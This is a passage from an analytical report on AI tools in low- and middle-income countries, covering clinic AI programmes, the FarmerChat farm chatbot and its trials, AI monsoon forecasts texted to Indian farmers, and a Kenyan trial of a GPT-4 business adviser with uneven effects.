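The largest plan to put AI like Penda's into other clinics is a programme by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI. They announced it in January 2026 with $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, aiming to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). It starts in Rwanda, and Bill Gates said it would then expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, none of which is a low-income country.

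The budget works out at $50,000 per clinic. At Penda's rate of $0.04 per visit, a clinic with 15,000 visits a year would spend $600 a year on the model, which should leave plenty for computers, connections and training. Those probably matter more, because AI Consult had little effect before Penda began coaching its officers. It is too early to expect results for patients. The announced target is a number of clinics, which the partners could reach without improving anyone's health, although OpenAI says it will judge success by whether care improves.

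The programme is now part of a larger Gates Foundation plan to spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said that efficiencies from AI can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

Uganda, another low-income country, has tried using AI to track fevers in four districts. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports that the system usually reached the same judgement as the village health teams. This is encouraging because disease tracking needs to be consistent. But agreement doesn't show that either was right, and a system that always agreed with the health workers would never correct their mistakes.

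AI may help most where there is no clinician to assist. Chad, also low-income, hosts more than a million Sudanese refugees, and the Global Fund and the government have sent mobile clinics into the camps to screen people for tuberculosis. There were no radiologists to read the results, so software reads them. The software is a specialised tool rather than a frontier model, and Sands gave no figures for its effect on health in the camps. But the alternative there was no screening, whereas AI Consult had to improve on a trained officer who already had a laboratory, a pharmacy and regular audits.

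## A farming chatbot: FarmerChat in Kenya, India and Ethiopia

Governments employ farm advisers, known as extension agents, to bring research on seeds, pests and fertiliser to farmers, but they employ far too few. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) puts the ratio at one agent for about 1,150 farmers in India and about 5,000 in Kenya. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate for Kenya of one per 1,000. FarmerChat, an app from the non-profit Digital Green, is meant to fill some of that gap.

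No trial has yet reported whether FarmerChat raises harvests or incomes. Trials of older phone-based advice, which used no chatbot, point to gains of a few per cent. Nearly all the evidence comes from Kenya and India, both lower-middle-income countries. Ethiopia is the only low-income country among the six that Digital Green lists.

### From a question to an answer

Farmers can put a question to FarmerChat by voice, text or photo. The app was one of five prototypes in a Gates Foundation project, the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform, which ran in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. All five work in broadly the same way. Collis and colleagues follow a farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who asks in Swahili when to plant her beans:

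1. Speech-recognition software turns her recording into text, and a translation model puts the text into English.
2. The system works out that the question is about beans and depends on the weather, so it requests a forecast.
3. It searches a library of vetted documents for relevant passages, such as planting calendars for beans in Kenya.
4. A language model writes an answer based on the forecast and those passages.
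5. The translation model puts the answer into Swahili, and speech software reads it aloud.

She hears the reply five to eight seconds after asking. The third and fourth steps, together called retrieval-augmented generation, let agronomists choose what the model draws on and trace a bad answer back to a document. But the search can still find the wrong passage, or the model can make something up.

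Digital Green first offered FarmerChat on the messaging service Telegram, then moved to an Android app because many rural users found tapping on pictures easier than typing. The app excludes people without a smartphone, who make up three-quarters of adults in Malawi. Collis and colleagues found that telephone lines were essential for reaching women and older farmers. Another prototype, a WhatsApp service in Kenya, grew out of a test with 150 users in Malawi.

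### What users say

Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reports that by June 2026 FarmerChat had reached more than 1.6 million farmers and given more than 8 million answers. That is about five answers per farmer, but probably a few farmers used the app regularly and many tried it only once.

For its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), the survey company 60 Decibels interviewed 450 Kenyans in July and August 2025, picked at random from a list of 7,131 people who had used the app since January. Of those interviewed, 70% said they had applied its advice in the previous 30 days, and 78% said their farming season had been "much better" because of it.

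The survey also checked what farmers said against the app's records. Interviewers, who could see what each farmer had asked but not how FarmerChat had replied, asked what the farmer had done as a result. Analysts later compared this with the reply. About 66% said they had acted on an answer, and 49% had done something that matched it at least partly. Only about a quarter had followed an answer completely. The title of 60 Decibels' summary of the survey, *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, is therefore true of about half of them, counting those who followed the advice only partly.

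Even a match between the app's advice and what a farmer did doesn't show that the app changed anything. One farmer asked whether to spray vegetables in the morning or the evening, learned that both were fine, and sprayed in the morning, which he might well have done anyway.

The survey had no comparison group, so good rains could explain some of the better seasons. Only 19% of the people 60 Decibels tried to reach took part, and those who had given up on the app had little reason to agree to a 40-minute interview about it. Half of those interviewed had a university or polytechnic education and 72% were men, although half farmed less than an acre. Even in this group, cost was a problem for some. One woman said her trainers had promised that the app would be free, but she usually needed a data bundle to use it.

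### The trial in Nakuru

A randomised trial in Nakuru County, Kenya, should give a better answer. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered it for a team from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) and two universities. It covers 600 villages and about 3,000 farmers, or five per village, over two seasons. A computer assigned the villages to four equal groups:

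| | No FarmerChat | FarmerChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No video | 150 villages | 150 villages |
| Video of a local farmer | 150 villages | 150 villages |

In the FarmerChat villages, staff help farmers install the app and show them how to ask good questions. The video is meant to raise farmers' ambitions and make them more willing to try new methods. This design lets the team compare the 300 villages that have the app with the 300 that don't, and check whether the video makes the app work better. If the video alone changed farming as much as the app did, encouragement would look more important than advice.

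In April 2026 the team added two smaller experiments inside the 300 FarmerChat villages, according to the AEA RCT Registry. In 100 villages, Digital Green introduces the app to more residents. In another 100, users meet to share experiences and give feedback. The remaining 100 get nothing extra.

The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and adoption of good practices, and their control over decisions. Harvests, income and food security are secondary outcomes. Use of advice is the weakest test, because installing an advice app almost guarantees that people get more advice. Better knowledge and changed practices would be stronger evidence for FarmerChat, and higher income would be stronger still. The worst result for FarmerChat would be that farmers stop asking questions within months and farm just as their neighbours do.

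A result of "no significant difference" would be harder to interpret. The registration doesn't state the smallest effect the trial can detect, but a standard formula gives a rough idea:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × D ÷ n)

Here n is the number of farmers on each side of the comparison (1,500), and D adjusts for the resemblance between neighbours. If that resemblance is modest, D is about 1.4 and the smallest detectable effect is about 0.12 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of harvests is half the average harvest, this equals a gain of about 6%. If only half the farmers in the app villages use the app, those users would have to gain about 12% for the trial to detect an effect. Good data on each farm from before the trial would let the team detect somewhat smaller gains.

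The trial also can't show whether a chatbot is better than a cheaper service, because the comparison villages get no other phone advice from the project. Farmers in those villages can download FarmerChat themselves, which would make its effect look smaller.

The trial is due to end in March 2027, and the registry lists no results so far. The Ethiopian study, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate, Bernard and colleagues, 2025), is still in the field and hasn't published results either. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a separate Kenyan pilot that runs until January 2027.

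IFPRI is also observing how farmers in India and Kenya use the app. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports preliminary observations that farmers were most interested in advice that suited their crop's stage and the inputs they could get, and that those with less schooling relied on voice. IFPRI has not yet published the full results.

### What older phone advice achieved

The closest guide to FarmerChat's likely effect is Ama Krushi, a free phone service in the Indian state of Odisha. It sends farmers a recorded message each week and lets them record questions, which agronomists answer within a few days. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025), Cole, Goldberg and colleagues offered the service to a random half of 13,675 rice farmers.

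In the first season, 94% of farmers with access engaged with the service, and the average farmer picked up 55% of the advice calls. Farmers' knowledge and practices improved by 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations. In the surveys, rice yield (the harvest per unit of land) rose by 1.74% and the total harvest by 4.12%. Cole and colleagues also cite a review of seven digital farming programmes in Asia and Africa that found an average yield gain of 4%.

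These gains are well short of the "double-digit" ones that the IMF team credited to AI advisory tools. They are also too small for the Nakuru trial to detect reliably, since it would need nearly six times as many farmers to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. If FarmerChat works only as well as Ama Krushi, the trial could easily miss its effect.

The service helped most in bad weather. In places with excessive rain in the first year, farmers with access had a 9% larger harvest than those without. In places with too little rain in the second year, farmers with access were 21% less likely to lose more than half their crop. The service made no difference where rivers flooded suddenly. The team tested several kinds of weather and several outcomes, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but both gains remained statistically significant after a correction for this.

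Satellite images showed a gain across all 13,675 farmers in the first year and none in the second. Cole and colleagues think outdated measurements of the planted area partly explain these mixed results. Precision Development, the non-profit that built Ama Krushi, employs two of the four researchers, and a third sits on its board.

Text messages to farmers have also been studied in low-income countries. AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa* describes six programmes that reached more than 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. Collis and colleagues cite that research and call the effect modest and the cost low. They also say that Digital Green's older videos increased farmers' knowledge and use of new techniques, citing studies that include one in Ethiopia.

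### Does personal advice work better?

Unlike a mass message, a chatbot can tailor its answer to one farmer's field. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) tested whether such tailoring matters in 257 villages in Kenya and the Indian state of Haryana. In half the villages, agronomists looked at smartphone pictures of farmers' crops and wrote advice for each farmer. In the other half, farmers got standard messages that followed the crop calendar. Both groups were due a message every two weeks for three seasons.

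Personal advice did no better. The two groups' scores on a six-question test differed by 0.004 points, and their use of recommended technologies and their yields did not differ significantly. The estimated effect on yield was a 2% loss, with a confidence interval from about a 6.5% loss to a 2% gain. A large yield gain from personal advice is therefore unlikely, at least in Haryana, which supplied most of the data. The interval for Kenya alone runs from a 19% loss to a 12% gain, so the effect on yields there remains very uncertain.

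In India, though, two-thirds of the personal messages to wheat farmers contained no advice, only remarks such as that the crop was doing well. Fewer than 2% dealt with a problem that the agronomist had seen in the picture. In Kenya more than half of the messages did, but farmers there gained no more knowledge. In both countries, farmers with personal messages were no more likely to think the advice suited their crops.

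Farmers who read their messages knew more than similar farmers who didn't, whichever kind of message they received, but this may be because keener farmers are more likely to read them. Ceballos and colleagues conclude that digital services should work on getting farmers to engage with advice before spending more on tailoring it.

That could favour FarmerChat, because somebody who types a question already wants the answer. But Ama Krushi calls farmers every week, while a chatbot mostly responds to questions. A farmer who hasn't noticed a pest, or doesn't know that her soil lacks nitrogen, won't ask about it. The best service might answer questions and also send regular messages that prompt farmers to ask them.

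### Accuracy and language

FarmerChat doesn't depend only on frontier models. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) says that the chatbot also uses smaller ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, which Digital Green fine-tunes (trains further) on its own examples.

Digital Green's own staff measured what this adds in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026). Experts in Bihar wrote model answers to farmers' questions, and the team broke each one into separate facts, such as a dose or a date, with about nine per answer. Fine-tuning raised the share of the experts' facts that GPT-4o Mini included from 26% to 50%. Precision, the share of GPT-4o Mini's facts that matched the experts', fell from 64% to 53%. An unmatched fact is one the experts didn't include, so it isn't necessarily wrong.

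Agronomists in the Gates project, by contrast, rated several language models highly on their questions and found no significant difference between them. Both findings can be right, because a short, sensible answer may satisfy an agronomist and still leave out the dose. Neither study tested the frontier models of late 2026. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, included 42% of the facts without fine-tuning, so a newer model might need less fine-tuning.

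Singh and colleagues also tested the systems on 200 questions about pesticides. About three answers from the fine-tuned system contradicted the experts, compared with about six from the ordinary models. Three contradictions in 200 answers are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 4%, so the test is too small to show that the system is safe for millions of questions.

These tests used written questions in English and Hindi, and speech input adds more errors. In Hindi, speech recognition software transcribed "mushroom" as the word for mosquitoes, so the system searched for the wrong subject. For Gikuyu, a language of central Kenya, three organisations recorded 275 hours of farmers' speech and built the best speech recogniser then available. The combined system still performed poorly once it had to translate the text, perhaps because Gikuyu spelling isn't standardised and the translation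 models were sensitive to accent marks.

### What an answer costs, and what a wrong one costs

*Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* (Rural Voice) reports that FarmerChat costs 33 rupees (about $0.35) per farmer a year, compared with 3,300 rupees for in-person advice. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the same hundredfold ratio in 2024, when the $0.35 was a forecast, so the newer figure may not be a new measurement.

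The two costs may not measure the same thing either. According to Pethe, getting one farmer to change one practice costs $35 in person and $3.50 by video. If the app's figure is instead a cost per user, and one FarmerChat user in ten changes a practice, the app costs $3.50 per change, the same as the videos.

The service could still be good value. A 1.74% gain on Odisha's average rice yield is about 41 kilograms per hectare. A farmer with half a hectare would get about 20 kilograms more, worth $5 if rice sells for $0.25 a kilogram, which is many times the cost of the service.

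A wrong answer can cost far more than that. Suppose a farmer's maize is worth $200 a season and good advice raises the harvest by 4%, or $8. If the app mistakes one pest for another, she might spend $15 on the wrong spray and lose 30% of her crop, for a total loss of $75. On these invented figures, the average farmer ends up worse off once such mistakes affect about one user in ten each season. At one in a hundred, the average farmer gains, but a farmer who gets the wrong advice still loses more than nine seasons' worth of benefit. Too strong a dose of pesticide can also poison the person who sprays it.

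Farmers may also be unable to act on a correct answer. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys maize, and recommends a spray she can't afford. In a survey of more than 800 users of the Gates project's five services, half of those who hadn't applied the advice said the reason was a lack of money or supplies. FarmerChat could help by suggesting cheaper treatments first, but some farmers would need credit or a subsidy before they could use any advice about sprays.

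## Monsoon forecasts by text message to 38 million Indian farmers

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would reach them, and updated it every week. Farmers didn't have to ask a question first, as they do with FarmerChat. The forecasts combined two AI weather models with more than a century of rainfall records. These models only predict weather, so they aren't frontier models, and the farmers never used AI. India is also a lower-middle-income country, not a low-income one.

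The forecasts beat the historical average, mostly in the first two weeks. An earlier randomised trial found that Indian farmers change what they plant when they receive a forecast. But no published trial has measured the 2025 programme.

### Why the first day of rain matters

In the southern state of Telangana, the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain and the average farm covers one hectare, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. A farmer who sows after the first shower may lose the seedlings if two dry weeks follow and have to buy seed again, but waiting too long loses part of the growing season. When the monsoon comes early, farmers can plant more land or a more valuable crop. When it comes late, they may do better to plant less or look for work in the city.

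Farmers make many of these choices before the rain starts, but India's public forecasts gave them little information to plan with. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) predicts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, about two weeks ahead, but that date is a poor guide to when rain will start elsewhere. For other regions, IMD forecast the monsoon's progress only one to three days ahead.

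### Learning weather from past weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change. This takes thousands of processor-hours per forecast, according to Outlook Business. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere about six hours ahead. To forecast 35 days ahead, it repeats this step about 140 times, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

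Training an AI weather model is expensive, but once trained it can run up to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), the University of Chicago group that led the choice of models for India. Google's NeuralGCM, which runs on a laptop, uses physics for the large movements of air and a neural network for small processes such as clouds. AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), learns entirely from data.

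Both models need to start from a detailed snapshot of the current atmosphere, which the large forecasting centres produce. A poor country can therefore run AI forecasts cheaply only as long as richer countries keep sharing their data.

### The benchmark

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, compared six AI models with IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model. They concentrated on central India's main monsoon belt, ran forecasts twice a week from early May and checked the predicted start of the rains against rain gauges. They also scored a simple alternative, the average start date in each area since 1901. A skill score compares the two:

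skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ historical average's error)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, one no better than the average scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

In the 2019–2024 seasons, nearly all the models beat the average up to 15 days ahead, typically by about two days. At 16 to 30 days, most did about as well as the average or worse. IFS and GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, kept some skill for about three weeks.

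The physics-based model was thus among the best. Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was consistently best and that there were too few seasons to rank them, although the University of Chicago said in its announcement that NeuralGCM and AIFS "consistently outperformed other AI and conventional models". They chose these two models partly for practical reasons. For example, GenCast needed about 100 times as much computing as the other AI models, and the code for another model wasn't public.

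The AI models' low computing needs helped most with testing. Most of the models had been trained on weather from 1979 onwards, which left only a few recent monsoons outside the training data. The team could rerun most of the models for every season back to 1965 and check the results against India's old rain records.

The 2025 season was a harder test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. A farmer who heard about the early start might have sown too soon. Forecasts based on the weather of 20 May predicted both the early rain in the south and the dry weeks in central India. Farmers received no other forecast of the pause, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025).

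| Forecasts for central India, 2025 | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6.0 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False alarms, 1–15 days ahead | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Missed starts, 1–15 days ahead | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6.0 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarms, 16–30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
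| Missed starts, 16–30 days ahead | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

Forecast skill, measured by the error in days, was 62% for AIFS and 58% for NeuralGCM in the first 15 days. At 16 to 30 days, it was −13% for AIFS and 18% for NeuralGCM. These figures come from one season and ten large areas.

### A fairer comparison, and the blend

Beating the historical average is a low bar, because a farmer can see whether it has rained. In one region, the average pattern gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who has seen no rain by then can rule out all the years when it came earlier. The rains start after 26 June in about 21% of years, so the chance is really:

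9% ÷ 21% ≈ 42%

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* to decide which forecasts were worth sending. The AI models alone didn't pass this test beyond one week ahead, so they built a statistical model that learned from past seasons how much weight to give AIFS, NeuralGCM and the farmer's own updated expectation at each forecast range.

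One week ahead, the blend's error (the squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened) was about 15% smaller than that of the updated expectation and 25% smaller than that of the plain average. The advantage shrank at longer ranges, but it held up to four weeks ahead in tests on 2000–2024 and three weeks ahead in tests on 1965–1978. The forecast is least reliable at its longest range, which would help farmers most with buying seed or renting land.

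The forecasts gave probabilities because farmers face different risks, so one instruction can't suit them all. Suppose a farmer who sows at the first rain earns an extra $30 if the rain continues and loses $70 if a dry spell follows. Sowing then pays on average only if the chance of a dry spell is below 30 ÷ (30 + 70), or 30%. For a neighbour with hardier seed who would lose only $30, the limit is 50%. If the chance is 40%, the first farmer should wait and the neighbour should sow.

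The ministry sent the texts in five languages through m-Kisan, its existing messaging system. Precision Development (2025), the non-profit behind Ama Krushi, tested the wording with farmers. The Odisha state government reached nearly a million more farmers by voice message.

Each forecast covered an area roughly 200 kilometres across and predicted the week the rains would start, not the day. In seven of the 28 areas, the rains had started before the first message went out. Arun Shanker, a plant physiologist at a government research institute in Hyderabad, called the reach impressive but said the messages should also cover soil moisture, heat and the crop's stage of growth, according to *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025).

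### The Telangana trial

The best evidence that farmers act on monsoon forecasts comes from Burlig, Jina and colleagues. *The value of forecasts* reports their experiment, which randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana to three groups. According to J-PAL, 497 households in 100 villages received a forecast. Another 248 households in 50 villages were offered insurance linked to the weather, which reduces a farmer's risk but gives no information about the season. The other 495 households, in 100 villages, formed the control group.

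The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, not from either of the AI models India used in 2025, and gave a likely start date for the monsoon about 40 days ahead. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* reports that it had been right in each of the past ten years and in about 73% of years when tested on the past fifty. A method that is right 73% of the time would be right ten years in a row only about 4% of the time, so the recent record may reflect improvement or luck.

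The researchers first asked farmers when they expected the rains, because the same forecast is good news to a farmer who expected a later monsoon and bad news to one who expected an earlier one. If the first plants 20% more land and the second 20% less, the average change is zero, even though both used the forecast.

Farmers who got bad news from the forecast substantially reduced the land they planted and some of their spending on inputs, according to *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, an earlier version of the paper. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that those who got good news planted more land, tried new crops and invested more before the harvest. Because the villages were chosen at random, the forecast very probably caused these changes.

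Accounts of the effect on income differ widely. The Chicago initiative describes substantial savings and losses averted. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (Graham and Hoyer, 2025) reports that the study found "an almost doubling of their annual income". That is hard to believe as an average, because farmers who received bad news responded by farming less, though it might describe one subgroup. With about 500 households in each group, the trial could also easily miss an income gain of a few per cent, the size of gain that older phone advice achieved.

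### Is it worth $100 for every dollar?

The economist Michael Kremer, who won a Nobel prize in 2019, said the programme was "likely generating more than $100 for farmers for each dollar invested by the government". Kremer co-directs the Chicago initiative, co-founded Precision Development and is a co-author of the paper on the blended forecast. The announcement gives no calculation, but any such estimate needs three numbers:

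return per dollar = share of farmers who change a decision × average gain from the change ÷ cost per farmer

The assumed cost is about 5 cents per farmer, made up of 1 cent for five texts at 0.2 cents each and about 4 cents for staff, computing and testing, which total $1.5 million. At that cost, a return of 100 to 1 requires an average gain of $5 across everyone who received the texts.

| Share who change a decision because of the forecast | Gain each of them needs |
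| --- | --- |
| 31% | $16 |
| 10% | $50 |
| 2% | $250 |

At the yield and price used for Ama Krushi, a hectare of rice is worth about $590. The middle row therefore implies a gain of about 8% of the harvest, which is possible, and the last row implies over 40%, which is not. Kremer's figure is plausible mainly because a text costs almost nothing. It is also much lower than Google's. If incomes of $1,000 a year had doubled, the return would be about 20,000 to 1.

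The gain per farmer is the weakest of the three numbers, because it has to come from Telangana, where the forecast arrived 40 days ahead. The 2025 texts gave less notice, and some arrived after the rain. They probably didn't go to Telangana, since Telugu, the state's main language, wasn't among the five languages used. But weekly updates let farmers correct their plans, unlike a single early forecast.

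### What farmers did in 2025

The government surveyed recipients through its farmer call centres in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Between 31% and 52% said they had adjusted their planting decisions, such as when to sow or which crop to choose, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026). The true effect of the texts is probably smaller, because farmers adjust their plans to the weather every year and the reported survey had no comparison group of farmers who didn't receive the texts.

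Asking farmers whether a forecast was useful is even less informative. In a 2024 pilot that reached 9.45 million farmers, 90% of those surveyed said the forecasts helped them make planting decisions. But 8.6 million of the recipients got IMD's forecast of total seasonal rainfall, a kind of forecast that earlier research found to be unrelated to actual rainfall, according to slides by Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024).

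Aitken and colleagues argue that a trial should measure farmers' decisions rather than their harvests. A farmer who hears that drought is likely may buy hardy seed that yields less. If the drought doesn't come, the harvest is smaller than it would have been with ordinary seed, but the choice was still sensible, just as buying fire insurance is sensible even in a year without a fire. One season's yields therefore can't show whether the forecast was useful.

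That is a good reason not to judge a forecast by one harvest. But the argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast correctly, and changed decisions can show only that the forecast has some value. Kremer's claim is about how large that value is, so supporting it requires evidence on income over several seasons.

A trial of the texts would be cheap. The ministry could randomly choose which districts get them first, then compare what farmers plant. It would have to randomise by district, or at least by village, because farmers share the forecasts. Parasnath Tiwari, a recipient in Madhya Pradesh, told the Chicago team that he had shared his with other farmers nearby.

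### The 2026 season

For 2026, the government moved to its own system, which IMD launched in May. Each Wednesday, the system combines AI with physics-based models to forecast the start of the rains up to four weeks ahead. It covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 15 states and one federally run territory, and these blocks are far smaller than the areas used in 2025. The minister who launched it put the error at around four days, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how far ahead the forecasts were made, since a four-day error would be good three weeks ahead but poor one week ahead.

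The season then severely tested the system. IMD had expected the monsoon to reach Kerala five days early, but the rains were late. By mid-June they had stalled, with rainfall 38% below normal nationally and 62% below normal in central India, according to *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026). The monsoon advanced into Maharashtra, Telangana and neighbouring states from 22 June, according to IMD's *Current Weather Status and Extended Range Forecast for the next two weeks* (2026).

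IMD doesn't appear to have published a comparison of its block forecasts with the actual dates, so it is unclear whether those forecasts predicted the stall. The government sent advice by text, WhatsApp, call centre and radio, but in July *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) listed weak local advice among the problems of small farmers who were running out of time to sow.

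### What another country would need

The programme avoids most of the obstacles that keep chatbots from poor farmers. Texts work on any mobile phone, are free to receive, and reach farmers without their having to ask a question. People wrote and tested the messages, so their quality doesn't depend on how well a language model handles the local language. In Malawi, texts could reach more than twice as many adults as a smartphone app.

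Sending forecasts by text message shifts the work to the state. India's agriculture ministry already had millions of farmers' phone numbers and a system for texting them. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) had a fixed network of 1,380 rainfall stations and records going back to 1901. Researchers also had to test the models locally, which took time and specialist staff.

Long records may be the easiest of these to do without. When Aitken and colleagues trained the statistical part of the blend on fewer years, that part lost skill, but the blend as a whole lost very little. A country still needs enough gauges to check whether a forecast was right. Forecasts in many poor countries also need more improvement. Masiwal and colleagues cite research finding that in some low-income countries a one-day forecast is less accurate than a seven-day forecast in a rich country.

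The Chicago team's programme for other governments started in 2025 with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria. Ethiopia is the only low-income country among them. The plan was to add 10 countries in 2026 and 15 in 2027. Development banks have committed funds to help countries send out forecasts.

The Gates Foundation is also paying the team to test existing models on rainy seasons and heatwaves in East and West Africa. Those tests need to come before any text messages to farmers, because a model that predicts India's monsoon may do badly elsewhere. Much of Kenya and parts of southern Ethiopia have two rainy seasons a year, and the models would have to predict both well.

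## An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

In 2023, Nicholas Otis and four other researchers gave 322 small business owners in Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Over roughly the next two and a half months, they asked the owners four times about their sales and profits. On average, the adviser made no clear difference. But owners who had been doing well before the trial seem to have earned about 15% more because of the adviser, and owners who had been doing badly earned nearly 10% less.

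The trial is unusual because it measured money, which the trials of AI in schools and clinics did not.

### How the trial worked

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) covers 640 business owners recruited through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI. Most sold food or clothes, farmed, or ran computer shops. Their average age was 26, two-thirds were men and 53% had finished college. The "low performers" in this trial were therefore doing badly compared with other young, educated people who use Facebook, and may have little in common with a market trader in a low-income country.

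In the study, 322 owners got the adviser by lottery, and the other 318 got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides, so the control group got some attention from the researchers without much help. Only one owner later mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business.

The adviser ran on GPT-4. Its instructions were to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, avoid costly ideas and answer each question with three to five suggestions. An owner could type a number to get more detail on a suggestion. The team warned owners that the advice might be wrong.

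The researchers surveyed everyone seven times between May and November 2023, three times before the adviser started and four times after. Each survey asked for total sales and profits over the past 7 days and the past 30 days. The team combined the four answers into one index:

index = average over the four measures of (owner's figure − control group's average) ÷ control group's standard deviation

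The team has published conflicting figures on the owners' earlier use of AI. The paper's appendix shows that 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, but according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the team's article for managers, 80% had never used ChatGPT or any similar tool. If the appendix is right, more than a third of the control group already had a chatbot to ask for advice, and the trial measured only what the WhatsApp version added.

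### The average and the split

The team compared owners who scored above the median on the index before the trial with those who scored below it. The figures come from a 2024 version of the paper by Otis and colleagues. The last column shows the estimates and intervals as monthly profit, converted using the control group's standard deviation of about 27,900 shillings.

| Owners | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Monthly profit, in shillings |
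| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | +1,400 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −2,500 |
| High performers | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +5,300 |
| Gap between high and low | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 7,500 |

The 2024 version gives the lower end of the last interval as −0.06, but the p-value of 0.013 beside it implies +0.06. In the published paper, Otis and colleagues put the gap at a little over 0.20. They say that low performers did nearly 10% worse and that high performers "may have benefited by over 15%". The caution about high performers is justified because their interval includes zero, whereas the harm to low performers is better established.

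Suppose a milk seller makes a profit of 15,000 shillings a month (about $94) and a café owner makes 35,000 (about $219). If the published percentages apply to them, the milk seller's profit falls to 13,500 and the café owner's rises to 40,250. The gap between them grows from 20,000 shillings to 26,750. Their combined profit rises by 7.5%, so the adviser would look successful if only the total were measured.

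The milk seller's loss could be larger. A fall of 0.09 standard deviations is about 2,500 shillings, or 10% of the control group's average profit (25,700). Low performers presumably earn less than that average, so the same fall would be a bigger share of their profit.

The overall result also doesn't establish that the average effect was zero. The interval runs from a loss of about 1,700 shillings a month to a gain of about 4,500, or from −7% to +17% of average profit. An average near zero can mean that the adviser changed nothing for anybody, or that it helped some owners and hurt others by similar amounts. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to offer the adviser, because in the first case it would waste a little money and in the second it would make some poor people poorer.

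### Why the same adviser helped some and hurt others

Otis and colleagues ruled out explanations one at a time, using all 4,810 messages that owners sent, the adviser's replies, and the owners' descriptions of what they had changed.

1. Low performers didn't ignore the adviser. About 90% of them asked it something, against 86% of high performers, and the typical user sent nine messages in the first group and eight in the second.
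2. The two groups asked about similar things, such as new business ideas, farming and money. When the team trained a program to tell from the questions which group an owner belonged to, it was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always naming the larger group.
3. They got similar advice. The typical user in each group received 15 suggestions, and the program couldn't tell the groups apart from the replies either.
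4. Both groups acted on it. A word in the adviser's replies was about 3 percentage points more likely to turn up in that owner's account of changes to the business, after allowing for the words in the owner's questions.
5. They made different changes. Among low performers, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised that by 12 points. High performers showed no such rise. With the adviser, they used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" or "headphones", which suggests more specific changes.

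One high performer started renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. A car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

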